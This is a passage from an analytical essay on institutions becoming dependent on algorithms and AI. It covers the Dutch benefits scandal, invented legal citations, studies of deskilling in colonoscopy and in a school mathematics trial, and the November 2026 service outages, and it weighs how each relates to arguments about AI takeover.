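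Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at finding those outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms. The better an algorithm is at finding tax cheats, the stronger the case for giving it authority, even if nobody can follow how it reaches its results. Danaher thinks this makes decisions less legitimate, even when they are correct, because the people affected can no longer understand them or take part in making them.

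Better accuracy would not remove this reason to worry about risk scores. If the Dutch model had been right 99 times in 100, the hundredth parent would still have been unable to find out what was wrong and answer it. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reply that parents are better off with an accurate model than with a fair hearing before officials who make more mistakes. The Dutch case cannot settle this, because both the outcomes and the procedure were bad. But procedure plausibly matters more when people cannot go elsewhere. The Dutch tax publisher Nextens reported that Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the regulator, called the violations especially serious because citizens have no choice about dealing with the government.

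Danaher worries mainly about reasoning that people cannot follow, but the Dutch tax authority withheld reasoning that it could have explained in a letter. His concern applies better to a large neural network, whose output nobody can reduce to a list of points.

### How much of the harm came from the model

One objection to using this scandal as a warning about AI is that harsh rules and prejudiced officials caused most of the harm. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair. Under the law, a family could lose its entire benefit over a missing signature, and the tax authority used a fixed threshold, not the model, to decide who had acted with intent. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

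Officials also discriminated without a model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. Civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

The size of the monthly selection also supports the objection. If the tax authority kept to 100 applications a month, the model sent about 7,200 to reviewers from 2013 through 2018. Even if every one of those had led to a wrongful demand, most of the 19,000 parents who had received compensation by mid-2021 must have come under suspicion in some other way, such as through the tax authority's investigations of childcare agencies.

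The law explains most of how severe the harm was. Thousands of families would still have faced ruin under the same law and the same officials without the model. If the law had been lenient, a parent with a high score would have had a late payment and a request for documents. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the parliamentary inquiry found algorithms had played a key part, but that finding could cover more than this one model, and a key part need not be the largest.

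Reliance on the model still explains some of the harm, including who suffered it. For parents whose applications scored close to the cut-off, not being Dutch could determine whether an official reviewed them, and under this law a review was dangerous. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). That figure also covers manual selection, so the model accounts for only part of the gap.

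The risk score could also make an official's earlier suspicion look like evidence. According to the report in the AI Incident Database, being on the tax authority's blacklist raised a parent's score, and an audit found that officials had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". A reviewer who saw only the final score could not know that a colleague's suspicion had contributed to it.

The tax authority said the model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, which is different from the risk that a parent was cheating. A reviewer who read a high score as a sign of dishonesty was therefore relying on it too much, even if it predicted mistakes perfectly. It is unclear how often this happened. Reviewers had little basis for disagreeing with a score, but that does not prove they usually deferred to it. The share of selected applications they cleared would be better evidence.

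None of this harm depends on the takeover premise, because the model was a points system and had no aims. The case is a weaker example of dependence, however, because the tax authority could have ended its problem with reliance by switching the model off. It could have chosen applications to check at random or relied on tips, and the benefit would still have reached most families.

Carlsmith expects harmful failures to lead to stricter rules, which could make a larger catastrophe less likely. The benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, yet in its annual report for 2023 the regulator warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed", as Dutch News reported. Even a scandal this serious may do little to prepare a country for more dangerous systems.

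Most of the remedies differ from those for an AI takeover. Allowing repayment in instalments, dropping nationality as an indicator and telling parents why an official had stopped their money would all have helped, but none of these concerns the goals of future AI. Amnesty's demand that governments stop using black-box systems for high-risk decisions could help with both problems, because meeting it would also keep more capable systems that nobody understands away from such decisions.

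### Invented citations in court filings

Courts now see a simpler kind of overreliance, in which people submit legal precedents without checking whether a language model invented them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, two American lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

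The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such cases. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The list grew by an average of about five entries a day, though some may be older rulings that Charlotin had only just found.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which it suspected AI use without confirming it. The list leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and fake citations with no link to AI. It includes people who represent themselves, so it is not a count of careless lawyers. It also does not give the number of filings prepared with AI, which is needed to calculate an error rate. The list has probably grown because people use language models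 more, judges check more, and more readers send cases to Charlotin.

The count does not measure harm either. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. But AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a warning from New York judge Linda Kevins that invented citations waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and can damage the reputations of judges named on fake opinions.

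Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use a brief with six invented citations as an example of overreliance. They point out that even skilled professionals accept plausible errors, especially when they lack the time or resources to check. The lawyers in *Mata* said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Answers from specialist tools that search a legal database first still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in such tools, although newer versions may do better.

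A lawyer, the judge and the opposing lawyer can all usually check whether a cited case exists, and the opposing lawyer has every reason to do so. In the Dutch benefits system, the reviewer could not see the reasons for the score, and the parents, who had the strongest motive to find a mistake, often could not learn what they were supposed to have done wrong.

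## Polish endoscopists: skill measured before and after AI assistance

A doctor performing a colonoscopy can see the evidence on the screen, unlike the Dutch officials who reviewed risk scores, but needs skill to notice what a machine has missed. Dennett assumed that people lose such skills when they stop using them. A study of experienced doctors in Poland tried to measure whether this happens.

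In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. The AI system in the Polish study marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

### What happened to the detection rate

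Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced the AI system in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before it arrived with those done without AI once the same doctors were using it on other days. They used about three months of examinations from each period, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction so that the doctors had time to get used to the system.

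The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before the AI system arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days when the system was off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 percent lower.

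The same doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of 734 examinations with the system on. That was higher than their rate without it in the same months, but no higher than their rate before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues think this may affect how to interpret the trials that supported such systems. An analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in those trials looked less carefully when the AI was off, some of the apparent gain came from a weaker comparison group.

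The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and the doctors found cancer in six examinations before and eight after. So there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths, but these were too rare to rule that out.

### Workload, patients and habit

The study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Workload changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have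 found fewer adenomas with or without AI. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this.

The later patients were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why the doctor had ordered the examination for 37 percent of the patients.

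With only 19 doctors in the study, chance could also explain some of the fall. Bhuta, a doctor who performs colonoscopies, told The Hospitalist that his own detection rate might vary by 8 percent or more by chance in such a small dataset. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, perhaps partly because their starting rates came from an unusually good few months.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose one in three months. Lack of practice is also a poor explanation, because the doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. It is more likely that they got used to having help and looked less carefully when they didn't have it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when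 AI was assisting them. Doctors could presumably correct this kind of overreliance faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable detector may put less effort into scanning each image and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. The study did not measure whether this happened. In their published reply, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions.

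### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

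The Norwegians counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. The percentages below can therefore be compared within each row but not between countries.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

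The only statistically significant change in Norway was that less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. When the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, they found that almost none of this improvement lasted after the AI was gone.

The two studies contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI, which fits a habit better than a lost skill. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, and if they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become reliant on it. For these doctors, the trial's confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two,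 so the trial does not rule out a loss.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies performed over three years at a single Japanese centre with AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at it improved. But doctors may get better for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

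Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it, although the groups were the same size. They suggest that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to have overlooked them. They thought an unrecorded difference between the two groups of patients was a more likely explanation. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents more cancers.

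The evidence for deskilling among doctors is thin. Scientific American's *Early results are in* stated in 2026 that reliance on AI degrades physicians' abilities. But *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning published later that year, found direct evidence of this in only one study, the Polish one.

### A trial with Turkish students

Researchers can be surer of cause and effect when they decide who gets the AI and then take it away. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023. Its four 90-minute mathematics sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum.

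The students practised in one of three ways. The control group had only textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third used GPT Tutor. Both programs ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. All the students then took a test without AI.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group, which never had AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but its users did not do much better than the control group. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much both groups had learned.

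Both programs used the same model, so the harm must have come from how students used it. Without GPT Tutor for comparison, the trial would suggest that using AI makes students worse at mathematics. Bastani and colleagues say students used the unrestricted program as a "crutch". A school can therefore avoid much of the damage without banning AI. The trial doesn't show which safeguard mattered more, because GPT Tutor had both hints and teachers' input.

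The Turkish students failed to acquire a skill, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost one they already had. Failing to acquire a skill is arguably worse for an institution in the long run, because a doctor who has grown careless can return to old habits, but someone who never learned can't. AI does not always hinder learning, though. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six Polish endoscopists after their training and found that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies. Six is too few to settle much, but a simple theory of deskilling would predict the opposite result.

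### Bainbridge, Vallor and Coeckelbergh on lost skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make human skill more important while also weakening it. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* was about industrial plants such as chemical works, where designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But people are bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens, and operators who rarely run the plant by hand get slower and clumsier at it. They are also likely to have to take over at the hardest moments, because the machine has already failed to handle the problem. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training.

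She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it by hand, which later generations will not have. The Polish endoscopists are such a first generation. If a hospital judges its ability to manage without AI by how well these doctors do, it may overestimate how well their successors would do.

In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to moral skills. Like Aristotle, Vallor thinks people learn to judge well by making judgements, as a carpenter learns by working with wood. If machines take over the situations in which people practise a virtue, fewer people will develop it. A soldier whose weapon selects its own targets gets less practice at deciding when to hold fire, and a family that leaves an elderly parent to a care robot gets less practice at caring. Vallor also thinks well-designed technology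 could improve moral skills. Her claim is harder to test than the one about endoscopists because there is no moral equivalent of an adenoma detection rate. But it could easily apply to a benefits official who never has to decide whether a parent's missing signature deserves leniency.

Mark Coeckelbergh's *The tragedy of the master* (2015) replies directly to warnings that robots and AI will enslave humans. Coeckelbergh argues that the main problem is that humans remain masters. He draws on Hegel's account of a master who makes a slave work for him. The slave becomes skilled and self-aware by shaping the physical world, while the master only consumes the results and comes to depend on someone he regards as beneath him. Coeckelbergh sees people who automate their work as being in the master's position. He argues that they are vulnerable because they need the machines, and alienated because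 they no longer deal with the world directly.

Supervising the machine does not solve this problem. Coeckelbergh considers the objection that the master still has to keep the automation running. He replies that monitoring is not work in the relevant sense, although repairing the machine is, because it takes practical know-how. He also recognises that machines do not always take over completely. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot still performs the operation, though at a distance and while highly dependent on the equipment. The Polish endoscopists are closer to their work than this surgeon, since they handle the instrument themselves and delegate only some of the looking to the AI.

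Coeckelbergh then questions his own argument. He is uneasy about describing technology in terms of slavery, and objects to the picture of humans and machines that such language assumes. His doubts are reasonable, because a polyp detector is nothing like Hegel's slave, who is a person whose recognition the master wants and who is changed by working. Coeckelbergh keeps the comparison mainly because it draws attention to relations between people, such as who gains power from automation and who loses a job. Even if the comparison fails, a hospital that cannot manage without a machine is still vulnerable.

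### When is a lost skill worth worrying about?

The obvious objection is that every useful tool weakens some skill, and it seems sentimental to mourn a skill when the tool that replaced it works better than people ever did. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. He was probably right that readers memorise less, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get those memories back. Calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, with little harm. Bhuta says that millions of machines have deskilled people in small ways and that society has mostly benefited.

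Some arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose an AI system raises the detection rate *g* points above its old level when it is on, and the doctors' rate falls *d* points below that level when it is off. Patients still gain on average if the system is off for less than *g*/(*g* + *d*) of examinations. With the trials' gain of 8.1 points and the Polish loss of 6.0, that limit is 57 percent. If doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already suffered the whole Polish loss, the real gain would be only 2.1 points and the limit would fall to about a quarter of examinations, which is still more downtime than most hospitals would tolerate.

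The objection assumes that the tool is better. In the Polish centres, doctors using AI found adenomas slightly less often than they had before they started using it. That difference could be due to chance, but those figures show no gain to make up for the loss of skill. Even where a tool is better on average, losing the skill can do harm in three situations.

**The tool can disappear.** Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, told the Science Media Centre that doctors used to AI might do worse than they did before they had it if a cyberattack suddenly took it away. A patient whose doctor then misses an adenoma may have another examination in time, but some failures can't be corrected later. *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review in The New Atlantis of Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*, describes two air crashes in 2009 in which the autopilot disconnected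 and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The crashes killed 50 people near Buffalo and 228 over the Atlantic. Carr blames automation for eroding pilots' skills, although the investigators' conclusions, as the review quotes them, concern the crews' monitoring and their loss of control of the situation. The reviewers accept that automation has tended to make flying safer. But it can also make the remaining emergencies harder to survive, so airlines need pilots who can fly by hand.

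People need the skill to check the tool. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for more than thirty hours after its GPS antenna was damaged. The crew trusted the navigation system despite clear signs that it had failed, and the ship ran aground. The system was still showing a position, so a backup that came on only when the screen went blank would not have helped unless someone noticed that the position was wrong.

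Calculators rarely cause this problem. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they are very reliable, replace one narrow skill and usually do little damage when someone gets a wrong answer. Language models make mistakes across many subjects, and people who rely on them may lose the critical thinking they would need to catch those mistakes. This difference will shrink as the models improve. If a system became so accurate that human corrections did more harm than good, the need to check it by hand would no longer be a reason to keep the skill. But an institution needs an independent way to find out whether its system is that accurate, and to notice if it stops being so.

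**The skill is valuable in itself.** Carr worries about losing a sense of agency and the satisfaction of doing something well, which are hard to measure and so easy to overlook. Intrinsic value is a weak reason to preserve skill at spotting adenomas, because patients care about avoiding cancer, not about their doctor's satisfaction. It is a better reason to preserve moral judgement or the ability to think through an argument, since most people would not want to lose these even if a machine could supply the answers. Someone who values skills only for their results will reject this reason but can still accept the other two.

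A polyp detector that draws boxes on a screen can fail in a cyberattack, miss a cancer or leave a doctor with less satisfying work. None of these harms requires an AI system that seeks power, so the worry about lost skill doesn't logically depend on the premise of an AI takeover. Lost skill and takeover may still be causally connected, because losing skills is one way people could gradually lose influence over their institutions.

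Most of the remedies have nothing to do with the goals of future AI systems. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the AI off, either on patients or in simulations. Separate measurement is sensible because a hospital that tracks only assisted results would not see its doctors' unassisted performance decline. Practice alone may not be enough, since the Polish doctors worked without AI in nearly half their examinations and their unassisted detection rate still fell. If carelessness caused the fall, they needed feedback on what they were missing more than they needed extra days without AI.

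## The outages of November 2026: services without a fallback

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, five large organisations lost systems that their customers or the public relied on. None of them has blamed an AI system, so these outages are mainly evidence about dependence on computers in general. They still matter for AI because organisations are now building it on top of similar systems, and because AI services also have outages.

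### Five failures in six days

Microsoft's email service failed first. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. Most affected users could not open their mailboxes, but Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, mostly kept working.

Microsoft traced the failure to its gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to its services. A fix released in July had introduced a defect that did no visible harm for three months. On 12 November an automatic system moved traffic from Teams onto the gateway that also carried email, while about 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was out of use for an unrelated reason. The extra load triggered the defect and servers froze. Their traffic then moved to the remaining servers and froze those too. More than 80 percent were unresponsive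 in under two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Recovery was slow because servers that came back froze again under the waiting traffic.

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped all US departures. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and traffic resumed at 8:15 (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, but planes already in the air landed safely.

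Those involved still disagree about the cause. The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had forced through a router installation in Arkansas without realising that the fibre-optic line had a fault. Bedford said this sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line and across the network, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says the router was sound and the contractor made the error. He has asked his department's inspector general to investigate, as MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports.

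JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had a milder failure on 16 November. According to *JPMorgan-Panne löst Bankenstörung in den USA aus!* (Hammer, 2026), users reported problems from 11:30 a.m. Eastern time. The bank said that transactions were normal again by about 6:30 p.m. Payments slowed, including some between Chase and other banks, but customers kept access to their money. Chase blamed a software bug in its own hardware systems.

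That evening United Airlines could not give its pilots the final weights of their aircraft, which they need for calculations before take-off. The Straits Times' *United Airlines says technology outage that delayed departures has been resolved* puts the disruption at about an hour, and Boston 25 News' *United Airlines resolves brief system outage; flights resume* (2026) at more than 90 minutes. By 9:50 p.m. the airline had delayed 811 flights and cancelled 28. It did not explain the cause.

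On 17 November an internal update at Apple disrupted sign-ins to its iCloud storage service for about four and a half hours, and the App Store for a shorter time. It also disrupted sales and repairs in Apple's shops. Many employees could not log in to their work systems, and even the internal website that tracks outages went down, according to The Straits Times' *Apple works to fix systems after update*.

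### What AI had to do with the outages

Microsoft described its failure as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and in its later report it also ruled out AI tools as a cause. Bedford said there was no evidence of an AI-related problem at the FAA. Officials and companies said they had found no sign of an attack. All of them had reputations to protect, and some of these denials came within a day of the failure. But Microsoft, the FAA and L3Harris later gave detailed explanations that describe familiar kinds of software defects and installation problems.

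AI played an indirect part in a sixth outage. In August the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find two severe flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of the world's websites. Details leaked in October, a day before the planned fix. Some governments took websites offline as a precaution (The Korea Times, *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws*, 2026), and organisations everywhere hurried to update their software. On 17 November an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down. The agency called this routine maintenance, but the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had not restarted properly after the PHP updates.

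Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that the NSA outage was the only recent one that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* quotes a newspaper report that experts blamed most of the failures on attempts to fix flaws found by AI, but the public evidence doesn't support "most". The FAA's problem began with a router installation. Microsoft hasn't said what its faulty fix was for, but released it in July, before Calif found the PHP flaws. Chase, United and Apple have published too little to settle the question.

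In the NSA's case, AI helped to cause an outage at an organisation that need not have depended on AI at all. The model helped to find flaws faster than people could safely repair them. The pressure to release fixes quickly will probably grow. Microsoft wants its urgent security fixes to reach the whole world within an hour, whereas an earlier one took five to six days, according to Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*. A faster release leaves attackers less time to use a flaw, but also leaves engineers less time to notice a faulty fix. Engineers can miss a fault even in a slow release. Microsoft took several weeks to roll out its July fix and still missed the defect.

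Ravi Venkatesan, a former chairman of Microsoft India, used the outages to argue against careless adoption of AI in the Hindustan Times. AI agents that book, buy and pay for people run on existing networks, so an office that uses them needs both the networks and the AI to work. Microsoft's outage offers some support for this, because tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft email returned errors while the email was down. Venkatesan also expects the people who know how to repair systems to leave as agents take over their work. His evidence for this is weaker, because it concerns air traffic controllers, who do not repair network equipment. The FAA cut its target for a full staff of controllers from 14,633 to 12,563, citing efficiency and automation.

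### When the AI itself is unavailable

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT users had trouble getting answers for more than ten hours. OpenAI said that a routine operating-system update had disconnected many of the servers that run its models. At the worst point, roughly a third of requests failed. The cause was similar to those of the November 2026 outages. Users complained widely, but complaints are not a measure of how much work stopped, and many users could try again.

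Italy provides better evidence. Its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

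The recovery does not prove that the programmers could manage without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians increased their use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some programmers may have recovered by getting ChatGPT back. Part of the initial fall may have come from time spent looking for a way around the ban. A breakdown at the supplier would test their dependence much better than a ban that people can evade in two days.

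The same economists found more mixed results in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban is a poor guide to what would happen now, because ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Hardly anyone had lost a skill through using it, and no firm had spent years organising its work around it.

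Two studies of financial markets found effects beyond programming. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had stock returns about 9 percent lower during the ban than less exposed ones. This estimate reflects what investors expected, which may differ from how much work went undone. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that investors traded less during short ChatGPT outages, particularly in companies that had just released news.

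These studies show that people used ChatGPT for real work and that losing it made a difference, but not that they depended on it, since the stock market kept running and programmers kept programming. Losing AI would be more serious for an organisation that has arranged its staff around it. For example, a hospital that relies on AI to read stroke patients' scans at night, with no specialist on site, could not make up the lost work the next morning.

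### Backups that fail together

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described the general problem as "apraxia", a medical term for the inability to carry out coordinated movements even though the muscles still work. A large technical system suffers from apraxia when one important link fails and the whole system stops, although most of its parts are sound. United's outage fits this description well. The airline had aircraft, crews and passengers ready to leave, but the pilots could not complete their calculations without one number from a computer.

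A fallback can prevent disruption, and some organisations had one in November. England's National Health Service switched to "other IT systems or paper records", according to Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. A union leader said that emergency call-outs appeared to be unaffected. But hospitals cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer. The health service's dependence on Microsoft therefore varied by function.

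Other backups helped cause or spread the failures. Microsoft keeps two gateways so that one can take over from the other, but moving Teams between them added load that helped trigger the defect. According to Bedford, the flood of messages at the FAA travelled over the backup line. A backup that shares traffic or equipment with the main system can fail along with it. Paper records are slow, but a software defect can't spread to them.

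To see how sharing an AI system affects risk, suppose ten hospitals each use a system with a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. They can use ten systems that fail independently or share one.

| Each day | Ten independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals without AI | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one hospital loses AI | 9.6 percent | 1 percent |
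| Chance that all ten lose AI together | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 |

The expected number of failures per day is the same in both cases, ten times 1 percent, or 0.1. With independent systems, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, so the average wait for such a day would be far longer than the age of the universe. With the shared system, it happens three or four times a year on average. Sharing also makes trouble-free days more common, but it leaves urgent patients with nowhere to go when the system fails, whereas the other nine hospitals could take them if only one had lost its AI.

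Each hospital's own risk is 1 percent either way, so its managers have no reason of their own to pay extra for a different supplier, even though variety would benefit the region. They might even choose the shared system because it is more reliable. If it failed on only one day in a thousand, there would be a tenth as many failures overall, but all ten hospitals would still lose their AI at the same time about once every three years.

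Using ten suppliers is not enough if they share a point of failure. Suppose all ten run their systems on one cloud service that fails one day in 10,000. The hospitals will then fail together at least that often, about once in 27 years, and nearly all the risk of a joint failure comes from the cloud service. Experts quoted in Daily Sabah warn that alternative suppliers may have the same underlying weakness. This applies strongly to AI, since many products run on a few companies' models and clouds. Sharing a model can also lead hospitals to make the same errors, even without an outage. If ten hospitals use the same scan reader, they may all miss the same unusual kind of stroke, and a second opinion from another hospital will be of little use.

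Microsoft plans to follow the same logic by making its failure zones smaller and dividing its gateway capacity into separate parts, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). If the ten hospitals were split into two groups of five, and each group had its own independent system, all ten would fail together on one day in 10,000 instead of one in 100. This assumes that a failure in one group cannot spread to the other, but in November a separate fault let Microsoft's failure spread past the barriers that should have contained it.

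### Weizenbaum and McCarthy on going back

An outage ends when engineers restore the system, but Weizenbaum was concerned with whether an institution could ever give its system up. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that a computer becomes indispensable once people have built it so deeply into a structure that removing it would fatally damage that structure. He admitted that this was close to a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that introducing computers into a complex activity "may constitute an irreversible commitment."

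Weizenbaum did not think society needed computers when it adopted them. On his account, American government and business could have developed differently after the Second World War, but they chose computers, reorganised themselves around them, and so came to need them. Office workers who say today that their office could not work without its system may be right, but the office may not have needed the system when it bought it.

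John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", attacked Weizenbaum's book in a 1976 review, *An Unreasonable Book*. He regarded computers as one more labour-saving technology. Without them, he wrote, people would work a little harder and get a little less for their work. He rejected the idea that paperwork would have overwhelmed society without computers, and thought Weizenbaum had conceded too much to that idea.

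The two claims are compatible. McCarthy was describing a society that had never adopted computers and would have trained clerks and built filing systems instead. He could be right that such a society would be only slightly poorer, while the one Weizenbaum described, which loses its computers after it has let the clerks go, might be in serious trouble for years.

November's outages give each of them some support. Chase's customers waited a few hours and NHS staff wrote on paper, which is close to working a little harder. But everyone expected the systems to return, so they could postpone whatever was too difficult to do by hand. A day without email is too short to test Weizenbaum's claim. An organisation would have to manage without its systems for months to find out which of the postponed work it could do at all.

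The FAA's experience after the outage fits Weizenbaum better. Duffy blamed L3Harris for the longest nationwide ground stop since 2001, and then told senators that changing contractors could introduce more risk. He suggested bringing in another company to monitor the network instead. He may well be right about the risk, since a new contractor would have to learn an old and complicated network while aircraft were using it. "Irreversible" is still too strong, because the FAA is slowly replacing the network. But reversing the commitment quickly is expensive and dangerous, and a supplier that withdraws its service may not give a customer time to do it slowly.

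### Could an outage be an existential catastrophe?

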